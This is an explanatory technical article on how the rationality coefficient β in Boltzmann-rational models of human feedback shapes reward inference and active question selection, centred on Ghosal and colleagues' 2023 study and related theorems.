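# How the Assumed Level of Human Rationality Changes What an AI Learns from Human Feedback

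## The noisy-choice model and its rationality coefficient

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote. The system learns a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour by how much the person wants them. People make mistakes, so the system also needs an assumption about how reliably their choices reflect their wants. Much of the field expresses that assumption as one number, the rationality coefficient β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found that assuming people to be more reliable than they are can make the learned reward much worse, and that estimating β from data helps even when people's errors are not random. They also found that the value of β changes which question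 is most worth asking.

A system that learns from human behaviour needs a model of human error. If a person steers a delivery robot across a lawn, they may like the short cut or may have missed the turn. A system that assumes flawless steering must conclude that the person wants robots on the lawn, while one that assumes random steering can conclude nothing. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common models of how behaviour relates to reward, which are perfect optimality, noisy choice, and a relative of noisy choice called causal entropy maximisation. It points out that the real relationship is much more complex than any of them, so the noisy-choice model, which contains β, is known to be inaccurate.

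### The choice rule

The noisy-choice model, or Boltzmann rationality, lets the probability of picking an option c grow exponentially with its reward r(c):

P(c) ∝ exp(β × r(c))

The probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. When β is 0, every option has the same weight, so the person picks at random. As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. When there are only two options, the probability of choosing the better one depends only on β and the gap between their rewards, and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)). With a gap of 1, the person picks the better option 52% of the time at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

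In this model, people make most of their mistakes when the options are close in value. At β = 1, the chance of choosing the better option rises from 73% to 95% as the gap between the options widens from 1 to 3. This is plausible up to a point, but real raters also make mistakes at some constant rate, however wide the gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), a precursor of today's methods for training chatbots on human preferences, therefore added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

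*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers one justification for the noisy-choice rule. If all we know about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best option on average, the rule is the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the one that adds no further assumptions. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

The formula uses β and the reward only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A β of 1 is therefore meaningful only for a given choice of reward units.

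### Feedback as a choice

Comparisons fit the noisy-choice rule directly. Jeon and colleagues' larger contribution was to fit many other kinds of feedback to it. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options the person could have taken, called the choice set. A grounding function then translates each option into robot behaviour, because only behaviour has a reward. For example, a person who can switch a robot off has two options, "off" and "do nothing". "Off" translates into the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and "do nothing" into the path the robot was about to complete. A person who hits the switch is in effect saying that the first path is better. Spoken instructions and physical corrections can be treated the same way. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes an implicit choice set. The designer has to guess it, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred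 reward.

Ghosal and colleagues apply the scheme to three feedback types. Write ξ for a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions.

In a comparison, the person sees two trajectories, A and B, and picks one:

P(A) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))]

For an emergency stop, the person sees the robot's planned trajectory and picks the time t at which it should end, from the T + 1 times between 0 and T. Each option is worth the reward the robot has collected by then:

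P(t) = exp(β r(ξ from 0 to t)) / Σₖ exp(β r(ξ from 0 to k)), with k running from 0 to T

Suppose the running total along a short plan goes 0, 1, 2, 1. The best moment to stop is the third, and the person stops then 28% of the time at β = 0.1, 53% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5, compared with 25% for a random choice. Treating the stop as a choice among all four moments gives more information than treating it as a choice between "off" and "do nothing", because the timing is also evidence against stopping a step earlier or later.

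A demonstration is a string of choices. In each state sₜ the person picks an action aₜ from all the available actions, and the probabilities multiply:

P(ξ) = Πₜ [exp(β Q(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(sₜ, b))]

Here b runs over the available actions, and Q(s, a) is a "soft" Q-value, which is the reward of the action now plus the discounted value of what follows, assuming the person keeps choosing noisily. Jeon and colleagues modelled a demonstration as a single choice among all possible trajectories. Ghosal and colleagues depart from this because actions in their setting sometimes don't have the intended effect, and a person who has to react when that happens cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance.

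### One value or several

These formulas allow the three values of β to differ, and there are good reasons to expect that they do. Steering a robot takes much more planning and dexterity than judging two finished paths. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had 15 people steer a robot arm from a keyboard. Many of them struggled, and one commented, "I had a hard time controlling the robot." A better interface or an easier task could shrink or even reverse the difference in β, so its value plausibly depends on the setting as well as on the feedback type.

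According to Ghosal and colleagues, most earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed a value, often by rule of thumb, and used it for every type of feedback. The comparison model of Christiano and colleagues leaves β out. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) learned from demonstrations only. Their counterpart to β expressed confidence in the expert, and they treated it as given for simplicity.

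This account of the earlier work is slightly too sweeping. Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 for demonstrations and no coefficient for comparisons, which amounts to two different values, both set by hand. Jeon and colleagues included a separate β for each signal in their formula for combined feedback. The field lacked a systematic test of whether measuring β for each type of feedback was worth the effort.

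Researchers still normally use a fixed value of β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a constant β as typical practice in learning from human preferences. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations need the designer to supply β.

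### From feedback to a reward

The likelihoods run from reward to feedback, and the system needs to go the other way. It does so with Bayes' rule. It begins with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies each by the likelihood of the observed feedback under that candidate, and rescales so that the total is 1:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, β̂) × P(r)

The result is the posterior, the system's probabilities over possible rewards after seeing the feedback. β̂ is the coefficient that the system assumes, which may differ from the person's true β. Suppose the system starts with two equally likely candidate rewards. Under the first, option A is better by 1, and under the second, option B is better by 1. The person picks A. From this same choice, a system with β̂ = 0.1 gives the first candidate a probability of 52%, one with β̂ = 1 gives it 73%, and one with β̂ = 5 gives it 99%.

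To act, the system has to reduce the posterior to something it can optimise. One option is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the single reward under which the feedback is most probable. Ghosal and colleagues instead use the posterior mean, the average of all the candidate rewards weighted by their probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir had proved that optimising this mean loses as little value as possible on average. Their proof uses the fact that the value of any fixed way of behaving is a linear function of the rewards. Its average value over all the candidates therefore equals its value under the average candidate, so the behaviour that is best under the average reward also has the highest average value.

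The main experiments use a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. Each tile has one of four colours, except for a goal in the bottom-right corner that ends the episode, and moves go wrong with probability 0.1. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for landing on each colour. Ghosal and colleagues consider only rewards of unit length (the squares of the four numbers add up to 1). This fixes the scale of the rewards, so β has a definite meaning within the grid. They then replace the continuous range of these rewards with 1,000 candidates, few enough to apply Bayes' rule exactly by checking each one. The setup is very small and leaves out the difficulty of finding the right features, but approximation errors in the inference cannot distort the comparison between one β̂ and another.

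The score is regret, the amount of true reward lost by acting on the inferred one:

Regret = 1 − (R_inferred − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

All three quantities are earnings under the true reward function. R_inferred comes from behaving optimally for the inferred reward, R_true from behaving optimally for the true one, and R_random from moving at random. If random movement earns 2, the best behaviour earns 10 and the system earns 8, regret is 0.25. A regret of 0 is optimal and a regret of 1 is no better than random. The measure forgives errors in the four numbers that do not change behaviour, which seems right for a system whose job is to act. (Ghosal and colleagues also report the squared error in the numbers themselves.)

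They compare three learners. The Default learner assumes β̂ = 1. The Fitted learner uses a β̂ estimated from the person's own feedback. The Oracle learner is given the true β when the simulated person follows the noisy-choice rule, and an exact model of the person's bias otherwise. No real system would have this information.

### Calibration

Fitted gets its β̂ from a calibration phase, in which the person gives feedback while pursuing a reward that the system already knows. In the simulations it goes like this:

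1. The experimenters draw four reward functions at random and give them to the person, one at a time.
2. For each of the four, the person gives five pieces of feedback of the type in question, which makes twenty in all.
3. The system now knows the reward, the options and the picks. Only β is missing, and the system chooses the β̂ under which those picks are most probable.
4. The system keeps that β̂ and uses it to interpret five new pieces of feedback about a reward it does not know.

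For a single pick c from a choice set, the quantity to maximise in the third step is β r(c) − log Σ exp(β r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. For comparisons and stops, setting the slope to zero shows that β̂ is the value at which the expected total reward under the model equals the total the person actually earned. If all twenty pieces are comparisons with a reward gap of 1 and the person gets 15 right, β̂ is log(15/5), or about 1.10. With 16 right, it is about 1.39. With all twenty right, β̂ has no finite value because a higher β always fits better.

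For simulated people who obey the choice rule, Ghosal and colleagues report mean fitting errors of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops, and they call the procedure highly accurate. These errors are hard to interpret because the paper gives one average per feedback type without the true values of β, and an error of 0.05 is trivial when the true β is 1 but serious when it is 0.1. The figure for comparisons is surprisingly low. By the standard statistical bound, twenty comparisons determine β only to within about a third of its value, even if the experimenter picks the most informative gaps. Perhaps the average covers mostly small values of β, or errors in opposite directions cancel.

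A more basic limit is that the person must adopt a reward that someone else gives them. Ghosal and colleagues chose the method for its simplicity, to find out whether a good β̂ is worth having, and they describe it as assuming that one can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. That assumption may be reasonable for tile colours or a driving simulator. But a person who has just read that green tiles are worth more than red ones has no doubt about what green is worth, so their errors are in execution, such as a late keypress, a badly planned route or a miscount. Someone giving feedback about their own wishes can make all of those errors and can also be unsure what they want. Calibration does not measure that doubt, so the resulting β̂ may well be too high for real use, which is more harmful than being too low.

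Ghosal and colleagues suggest instead fitting β̂ to ordinary feedback by averaging over the unknown rewards. For each possible β, the system computes how probable the feedback is under every candidate reward, weights the results by the candidates' probabilities and adds them up. It then keeps the β with the highest total. The estimate depends on how consistent the person's choices are. A high β fits well if a single reward explains nearly all of them, and a low β fits well if every candidate leaves many unexplained. The scale of the reward must still be fixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), which estimates reward and reliability jointly from preference data, fixes one part of the reliability function in advance because the two would otherwise be indistinguishable.

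Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had already taken a similar approach, with a robot arm that keeps a joint posterior over the reward and β. Their work also shows that a low estimate of β is ambiguous. In one of their examples, a person keeps pushing the arm down because they want cups to stay near the table, but the robot cannot represent distance to the table. No candidate reward explains the pushes, so the estimate of β falls, although the person is acting fairly consistently. Bobu and colleagues use this drop as a warning that the robot's set of candidate rewards is too limited, but it also confounds attempts to measure how reliable the person is. Calibration avoids this confound by supplying the reward itself.

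## What a wrong coefficient does to learning from one type of feedback

Suppose again that a system has two equally likely candidate rewards. Reward 1 makes option A worth 1 and option B worth 0, and reward 2 reverses the values. Reward 1 is the true one, but this time the person makes five noisy choices and picks B in three of them. Someone with a true β of 0.1 gets at least three of five such choices wrong about 45% of the time. Each B multiplies the odds on reward 2 by exp(β̂) and each A divides them by the same amount, so the one extra B leaves the odds on reward 2 at exp(β̂) to 1. The system's belief in the wrong reward is then 52.5% at β̂ = 0.1, 73% at β̂ = 1 and 99.3% at β̂ = 5.

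If there is also an option C worth 0.6 under both rewards, the choice depends on β̂. With β̂ = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.525 for B and 0.475 for A, so the system takes C and gets 0.6. With β̂ = 1 or 5, the expected reward for B is above 0.6, so the system takes B and gets 0. The system switches from C to B at a β̂ of about 0.41.

Caution can also reduce the reward obtained. If the person had picked A four times in five, the system with β̂ = 0.1 would give reward 1 a probability of only 57% and would still take C, while the more confident systems would take A and get 0.4 more. Caution helps only because C is available. Without C, all three systems would take B, the option the person actually picked most often.

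### Overestimating and underestimating β

Ghosal and colleagues first simulated people who obey the noisy-choice rule, with a range of true β values. Default's fixed β̂ of 1 is too high for the noisier people and too low for the more reliable ones. When people are very noisy, Default has much higher regret than Fitted, which does about as well as Oracle. When people are more reliable than Default assumes, all three learners have similar regret. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer who cannot estimate β well should underestimate it rather than overestimate it.

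Underestimation does raise the squared error in the four reward numbers, and a likely cause is that it shrinks the estimated reward vector. The candidate rewards all have length 1 and point in all directions, so their average is short when the system is unsure. For comparisons with a small β̂, the posterior mean is roughly β̂/8 times the summed feature differences between the chosen and rejected trajectories, so lowering β̂ further shortens the vector without changing its direction. As long as only tile colours earn reward, the best route depends on the direction alone. An estimate that points exactly the right way but has length 0.5 therefore has a squared error of 0.25 and a regret of 0. Ghosal and colleagues suggest instead that the inferred reward differs from the true one by a constant, which can leave behaviour unchanged. This seems less likely because reaching the goal ends the episode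 in their grid, so adding a constant to every tile changes the benefit of walking longer.

This also suggests that the advice may be less reliable for tasks with an option like C, whose known value makes the size of the inferred reward matter. The grid has no such option, so a β̂ that is far too low could do more harm in those tasks than in these tests.

### Three propositions

Ghosal and colleagues support the asymmetry with three short propositions, which are weaker than they look.

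A low β̂ can lead the AI to learn the wrong reward even when the person always chooses optimally. Proposition 1 is wrong that the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β̂. Its printed proof drops the denominator of the choice rule, so it ignores how the chosen option compares with the alternatives. Take two options with features (1, 0) and (0, 0), and true weights (0.6, 0.8), which have unit length. The first option is worth 0.6 and the second is worth 0, so a perfect chooser picks the first. At β̂ = 1, the true weights give this choice a probability of 65%, but the weights (1, 0) give it 73%. The wrong weights fit better at every β̂ above 0. They would cause a mistake once an option with features (0, 1) appeared, because its true value is 0.8 and they give it a value of 0.

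When the person picks the best option, raising β̂ never lowers the probability of that pick under the true reward, and this probability is never lower than it would be under random choice.

Proposition 3 concerns mistakes. It states that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward decreases exponentially as β̂ increases. The proof establishes only a ceiling:

P(choice | true reward, β̂) ≤ exp(−β̂ × shortfall)

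Here the shortfall is the difference in true reward between the best option and the chosen one. When the person picks a worse option, the likelihood of that choice falls from the start as β̂ increases if there are two options, but it can rise first if there are three. Suppose the options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the person picks the one worth 0.9. The likelihood is 33% at β̂ = 0, 42% at β̂ = 2, 27% at β̂ = 10 and 12% at β̂ = 20. A moderate β̂ fits a person who avoids the terrible option but narrowly misses the best one, while a very high β̂ makes even a small miss very unlikely.

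Proposition 2 states that the system becomes more confident as β̂ increases. The proof compares β̂ = 0, where the feedback changes nothing, with the limit of infinite β̂, where only rewards that make the choice optimal keep any probability. Confidence need not grow steadily between these extremes. Suppose the three-option example also includes a rival reward under which all the options are equally good, and the two rewards start with even odds. The probability of the true reward rises to 56% at β̂ = 2, returns to its starting value of 50% near β̂ = 7, and falls to 26% at β̂ = 20.

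The proof of Proposition 2 also considers only one choice. After several inconsistent choices, there may be no reward that makes all of them optimal. A very high β̂ then concentrates belief on the reward with the smallest total shortfall. In the opening example, the total shortfall is 3 under the true reward and 2 under the wrong one, which is why β̂ = 5 leads to near certainty in the wrong reward. The propositions show a danger at high β̂, but they do not prove that a lower β̂ is always safer. Most of the support for that advice comes from the simulations.

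### When a wrong β is harmless

Two theorems seem to contradict this. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's reward from a series of orders. The paper's β is the reciprocal of the usual one, so a large value means a noisy person. In the usual notation, the person orders action a with probability proportional to exp(β θ·φ(a)), where φ(a) lists the action's features and θ the weight the person puts on each. By Theorem 5 of the paper, a robot acting on the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ takes the same actions whether it assumes a wrong β̂ or the true β.

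The orders depend on β and θ only through their product, so fitting the data gives a best-fitting product, η. A robot that assumes β̂ infers θ = η/β̂, and one that knows the true β infers θ = η/β. The first estimate is the second multiplied by β/β̂, and multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change which action is best. Milli and colleagues suggest that this may explain why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method equivalent to maximum likelihood with β = 1, works well in practice.

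The wrong β is harmless here only in the sense that the right β would have led to the same action. If the human chose B over A three times out of five, a maximum-likelihood learner that can fit any size of gap between A and B prefers B at every β̂, including the true β. With a third option, C, of known value, a wrong β could change the action, because comparing B with C requires the size of the gap between A and B as well as its sign.

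Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for demonstrations. A learner that uses the noisy-choice model with the wrong β̂ still infers a reward that correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving (Theorem 3.2). They assume unlimited data, so the learner in effect knows how often the person takes each action in each state.

The grid tests lack this protection for three reasons. First, every candidate reward has length 1. A person with β = 0.1 and a reward of length 1 behaves like a person with β = 1 and a reward of length 0.1, but Default has no candidate of length 0.1. Skalse and Abate extend their theorem to restricted sets of rewards only if some permitted reward reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, and here generally none does. The system cannot adjust the length, so a wrong β̂ can change the inferred direction. In comparisons, every choice influences the estimate when β̂ is low,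 but when β̂ is very high, almost all the influence comes from choices that would be mistakes under the candidate reward.

The amount of data also matters, because the learners get only five pieces of feedback, while Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes an unlimited supply. Finally, the learners act on the posterior mean, and by the second half of Theorem 5, a robot that does this is not robust to a wrong β̂. The prior does not rescale with β̂, so β̂ determines how much weight the evidence gets relative to the prior. Maximum likelihood avoids this sensitivity but loses the hedging that made the cautious system take C.

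Bajgar and colleagues more recently tested how the effect of a wrong β̂ depends on the amount of data. They generated grid-world demonstrations at four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and trained their Bayesian learner on each set, using each of the four values as β̂. They ran this with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations over 30 random seeds, and measured how far the learner's probability for the best action differed from the demonstrator's. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a less reliable person than the real one. With more, the correct β̂ mattered more, though slight underestimation still seemed better than overestimation. These results support the asymmetry with a different algorithm, but they concern predicted actions, so they do not show how much reward a learner would lose by using a wrong β̂.

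### Errors that lean one way

Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only departure from the noisy-choice model that is sure to preserve the ranking. They also show that a learner with the wrong discount factor, or the wrong beliefs about what actions do, is not guaranteed to find even the optimal behaviour. People plausibly differ from the model in both respects, because they can be short-sighted or over-optimistic.

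To simulate such systematic biases, Ghosal and colleagues follow *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) and alter the Bellman update, the rule that computes a state's value from the immediate reward and the value of the states that follow. The simulated person then chooses noisily, with β = 1, based on the distorted values.

- Short-sightedness, or myopia, is a lower discount factor γ. At γ = 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for one eighth of its value.
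- Extremal bias makes the most intense moment dominate. The person replaces the usual sum with the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV, where r is the immediate reward and V the value of the next state. As α approaches 1, only the highest reward along the path matters.
- Optimism multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(τ × its value) and rescales. If a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and success is worth 1 more than a slip, a person with τ = 1 believes the chance of success is 96%. A pessimist with τ = −1 believes it is 77%.

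For demonstrations, fitting β̂ reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias, but regret often stayed well above Oracle's. When a person had both biases, with γ and α at 0.5, regret was 0.37 for Default, 0.11 for Fitted and 0.05 for Oracle. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the difference between Fitted and Oracle could be noise. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons but made no significant difference for myopic stops. Under optimism, Fitted did no better than Default, and regret rose for both as τ moved away from 0.

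Fitting β̂ can help even when a person's errors are not random, although β̂ represents random noise. This is probably because a learner that does not model the bias treats a biased person as unreliable, so the fitted β̂ falls and the learner gives the feedback less weight. A further test with myopic demonstrations supports this explanation. Just lowering Default's β̂ from 1 to 0.5 brought Default closer to Fitted and Oracle, and raising β̂ to 5 made Default worse. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding overconfidence in the feedback, which does not require modeling the bias.

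Lower confidence cannot help if all rewards fit the behaviour about equally well under the noisy-choice model. Ghosal and colleagues checked this by computing the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the biased behaviour and the noisy-choice behaviour for many other rewards. Every reward fitted about equally badly under extreme optimism or pessimism (τ = ±40) and about equally well under extreme myopia (γ = 0.1), so in both cases the learner had no basis for preferring the true reward. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the inferred reward is right. A stable β̂ is no evidence either, because under extremal bias the fitted value hardly varied from one reward to another, yet Fitted still did worse than Oracle at some strengths of the bias.

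### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of error

Chan and colleagues had been more pessimistic about treating biased people as merely noisy. They used 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate rewards, and scored learners by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score about 4.2. A learner that assumed noisy choice could score higher, which is worse. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. The learner that assumes noisy choice infers that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one.

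Their learner used a fixed β̂ of 10, however, so it could not return to its prior by lowering β̂ to 0. Log loss also penalises confident errors without limit, whereas regret depends only on what the learner does. Their result probably combines the effect of using the wrong kind of model with the effect of overestimating β, and the success of Fitted suggests that the second effect is substantial.

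Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy choice. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also helped, such as a low discount factor for a person who plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Bias can also make behaviour more informative about the reward. In a simulated motorway merge with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so their behaviour supplied only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. Drivers who planned three steps ahead supplied 0.70. A learner with the right model of the bias can use this information, whereas lowering β̂ only makes the learner give the behaviour less weight.

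*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a roughly right model is good enough in general. It first shows that such a model can fail when actions are continuous. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. Each observed action is the person's most probable one, so the error doesn't come from an unlucky sample.

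Hong and colleagues' construction is contrived. It raises the person's action probabilities only in tiny windows around the actions in the data, and only under one reward far from the true one. The windows are so narrow that overall behaviour barely changes, but they contain all the learner's data.

Their second result rules out such spikes by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters then satisfies:

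expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence of the person's behaviour from the model

This bound gives another view of the asymmetry in β. If a comparison has a reward gap of 1 and the person's true β is 1, assuming β̂ = 5 gives a divergence of 0.77. Assuming β̂ = 0.1 gives only 0.09, although that estimate is wrong by a larger factor. The divergence is large when the model assigns very low probability to choices the person often makes. The example is only suggestive, because c also depends on β̂.

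Strong log-concavity can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which moving up is best when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Even when the assumption holds, the bound can be too loose to be useful. For myopia, their bound on the divergence is a multiple of the error in the discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.98, the bound is 320. By comparison, mistaking a person who picks among four actions at random for one who picks a particular action 99% of the time gives a divergence of only about 2.9.

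Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate the landings of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity. As they gradually moved the learner's human model from near-optimal play towards that policy, the inferred landing site became steadily more accurate.

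Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, dispute the way Hong and colleagues measure success. Doubling every reward can produce a large squared error without changing any behaviour, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs have a small squared error between them but lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead compare rewards by how the rewards rank ways of behaving, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They also call their earlier framework blunt because it treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so a discount factor of 0.98 in place of 0.99 fails just as 0.1 does.

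## Combining feedback types and choosing which question to ask

A learner with only one type of feedback can sometimes make up for a wrong β̂ by rescaling the reward. With two types, it has two coefficients but still only one reward to rescale. Suppose a person's true β is 0.5 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons. A learner that assumes 1 and 10 can fit the person exactly by halving all its rewards. A learner that assumes 1 for both can't fix the error by rescaling, because the ratio between its coefficients is wrong.

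Take the two opposite rewards from before, where option A is better by 1 under reward 1 and option B is better by 1 under reward 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat every piece of feedback as a pick between A and B. The person picks B in two demonstrations and A in one comparison. If the two rewards start out equally likely, the odds on reward 2 are

exp(2 × β̂ for demonstrations − β̂ for comparisons) to 1

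With β̂ = 1 for both demonstrations and comparisons, reward 2 gets a probability of 73%. With β̂ = 0.1 for demonstrations and β̂ = 3 for comparisons, one comparison counts as much as thirty demonstrations, and reward 1 gets a probability of 94%.

Only the ratio of the two coefficients determines which reward the system prefers, while multiplying both by the same factor changes how sure it is. Even a maximum-likelihood learner that can fit any size of gap between A and B will prefer A if the coefficient for comparisons is more than twice the one for demonstrations, and B if it is less. Milli and colleagues' theorem that a wrong β̂ is harmless for such a learner therefore does not extend to a wrong ratio.

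People may also choose which type of feedback to give, and Jeon and colleagues point out that this choice is evidence too. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests stopping it was the better intervention. Their model of this "meta-choice" has its own β, which is another coefficient to get right.

### Choosing a question by expected information

In active learning, the system chooses its own questions, including the type of feedback and the starting state or trajectories to ask about. Ghosal and colleagues have it pick the question x with the highest expected information gain:

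gain(x) = E_c [ D_KL( P(r | c, x) ‖ P(r) ) ]

For each answer the person might give, the system computes its posterior over rewards and uses the KL divergence to measure how far that posterior is from its current beliefs. It then averages these distances, weighting each by the current estimated probability of the answer. The system can go through every possible answer for comparisons and stops, but there are far too many possible demonstrations, so Ghosal and colleagues sample a few for each starting state and candidate reward.

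The same quantity can be written as a difference between two entropies, where the entropy H measures uncertainty in bits:

gain(x) = H(c | x) − E_r [ H(c | x, r) ]

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the reward, because the person's answers are noisy. A good question has an answer that the system cannot predict but the person can give reliably. Volume removal, a standard method when Bıyık and colleagues wrote *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, omits the second term and selects questions whose answers are all equally likely. They prove that asking the person to compare a trajectory with itself is an optimal question by that standard, even though its expected information gain is zero.

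β̂ determines how large the second term is. In the example with two rewards, before any feedback, a pick between A and B has an expected gain of 0.0018 bits at β̂ = 0.1, 0.16 bits at β̂ = 1 and 0.72 bits at β̂ = 3. A system that assumes 1 for both types sees no difference between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. One that assumes 0.1 and 3 expects about 400 times as much from the comparison. In active learning, β̂ therefore does two jobs, because it affects which question the system asks as well as how it interprets the answer.

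### When comparisons are more informative than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues gave all the feedback types in their grid the same β and computed the information gain from the best question of each type. Demonstrations gave the most information when the person was highly reliable, but comparisons gave more than demonstrations when the person was noisy. This happened even though a person giving a demonstration chooses from everything the robot could do, whereas a comparison offers only two options and can yield at most one bit.

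They explain the crossover with a toy environment. The true reward lies along one of N directions and has a positive or negative sign, which makes 2N candidates. Each direction has one bold option and K cautious options for each sign. A bold option earns a large reward if its sign is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong, while a cautious option gains or loses less. If the true reward lies along another direction, all of a direction's options are worth the same small amount, so the person has no reason to prefer any of them. In a demonstration, the person picks from the whole menu. In a comparison, the system offers only the two bold options for a single direction.

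Take K = 5, with stakes of 1 for bold options and 0.5 for cautious ones, and a value of 0.1 for options along the wrong direction. The expected gains in bits are then:

| Directions and question | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1, comparison | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| N = 1, demonstration | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| N = 2, comparison | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| N = 2, demonstration | 0.12 | 1.55 |

When N = 1, a comparison is more informative than a demonstration at every finite β above 0. The only unknown is the sign, and a bold pick reveals as much about it in either one. But a demonstrator sometimes makes a cautious pick, which reveals less and which a comparison doesn't allow.

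With two directions, the comparison has a 50% chance of testing the wrong one and getting a random answer, which halves its expected gain. A reliable demonstrator chooses the right bold option, which reveals both the direction and the sign. A noisy demonstrator mostly chooses cautious or irrelevant options because there are so many of them. Which problem is worse depends on β, so the ranking of comparisons and demonstrations reverses as β changes.

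The crossover in the grid may also occur because a shared β does not make the two tasks equally hard. For a comparison, the system can look for two paths whose total rewards are far apart. If they differ by 20, a person with β = 0.1 picks the better path 88% of the time. The gap between two actions at a single step of a demonstration is usually much smaller. If that gap is 1, the same person picks the better action only 52% of the time.

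### Demonstrations first?

These results limit the popular rule of starting with demonstrations and then refining the reward with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) used demonstrations to build a rough prior over rewards, because searching a large space with binary answers is inefficient. The combined method needed far fewer comparisons than a standard method that used comparisons alone.

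Jeon and colleagues found the same order when they let the system choose its questions. Over ten rounds of questions in 25-by-25 grids, run for each of 50 true rewards, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best later. However, the system deleted every reward under which the person's answer was not optimal, which amounts to assuming an infinite β. Demonstrations should do best under that assumption, so the experiment does not support the rule for people who demonstrate badly. The selection method also slightly favoured demonstrations, because it judged them by the average set of rewards they would leave but judged comparisons by the worst case.

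A theorem by Bıyık and colleagues seems to support the rule more generally. It states that collecting demonstrations before choosing comparisons gives at least as much information as the reverse order. The argument is that a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, while the system can choose better comparisons after seeing the demonstrations. This is convincing for a single comparison. For a series, the proof also requires that comparisons chosen one at a time after the demonstrations give at least as much total information as those chosen before them, which is not guaranteed.

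The theorem compares two orders for the same demonstrations and does not show whether they were worth collecting. A designer who already has demonstrations should use them before asking any questions. But if the demonstrator is clumsy and there is time for only ten questions, it may be better to ask for ten comparisons than to collect demonstrations.

### Separating the two jobs of β̂

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether the correct coefficients matter more for choosing questions or for interpreting feedback. They ran four versions of the active learner, which used the correct coefficients for only the first task, only the second, both or neither, and the default value otherwise.

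In the main test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the default was 1 for all three. The correct β values were particularly important for choosing which type of feedback to request, because comparisons were by far the most reliable and a system needs the correct values to select them. Once it has asked for comparisons, interpreting the answers with β̂ = 1 underestimates the person's rationality, which is less harmful than overestimating it.

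In a second test, the true β was 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the system assumed 10 for all of them. This time, using the correct β to interpret feedback mattered more than using it to choose which type to ask for. Even with the wrong values, the system mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable type, so correcting the selection changed little. But it then interpreted those demonstrations with a β ten times too high.

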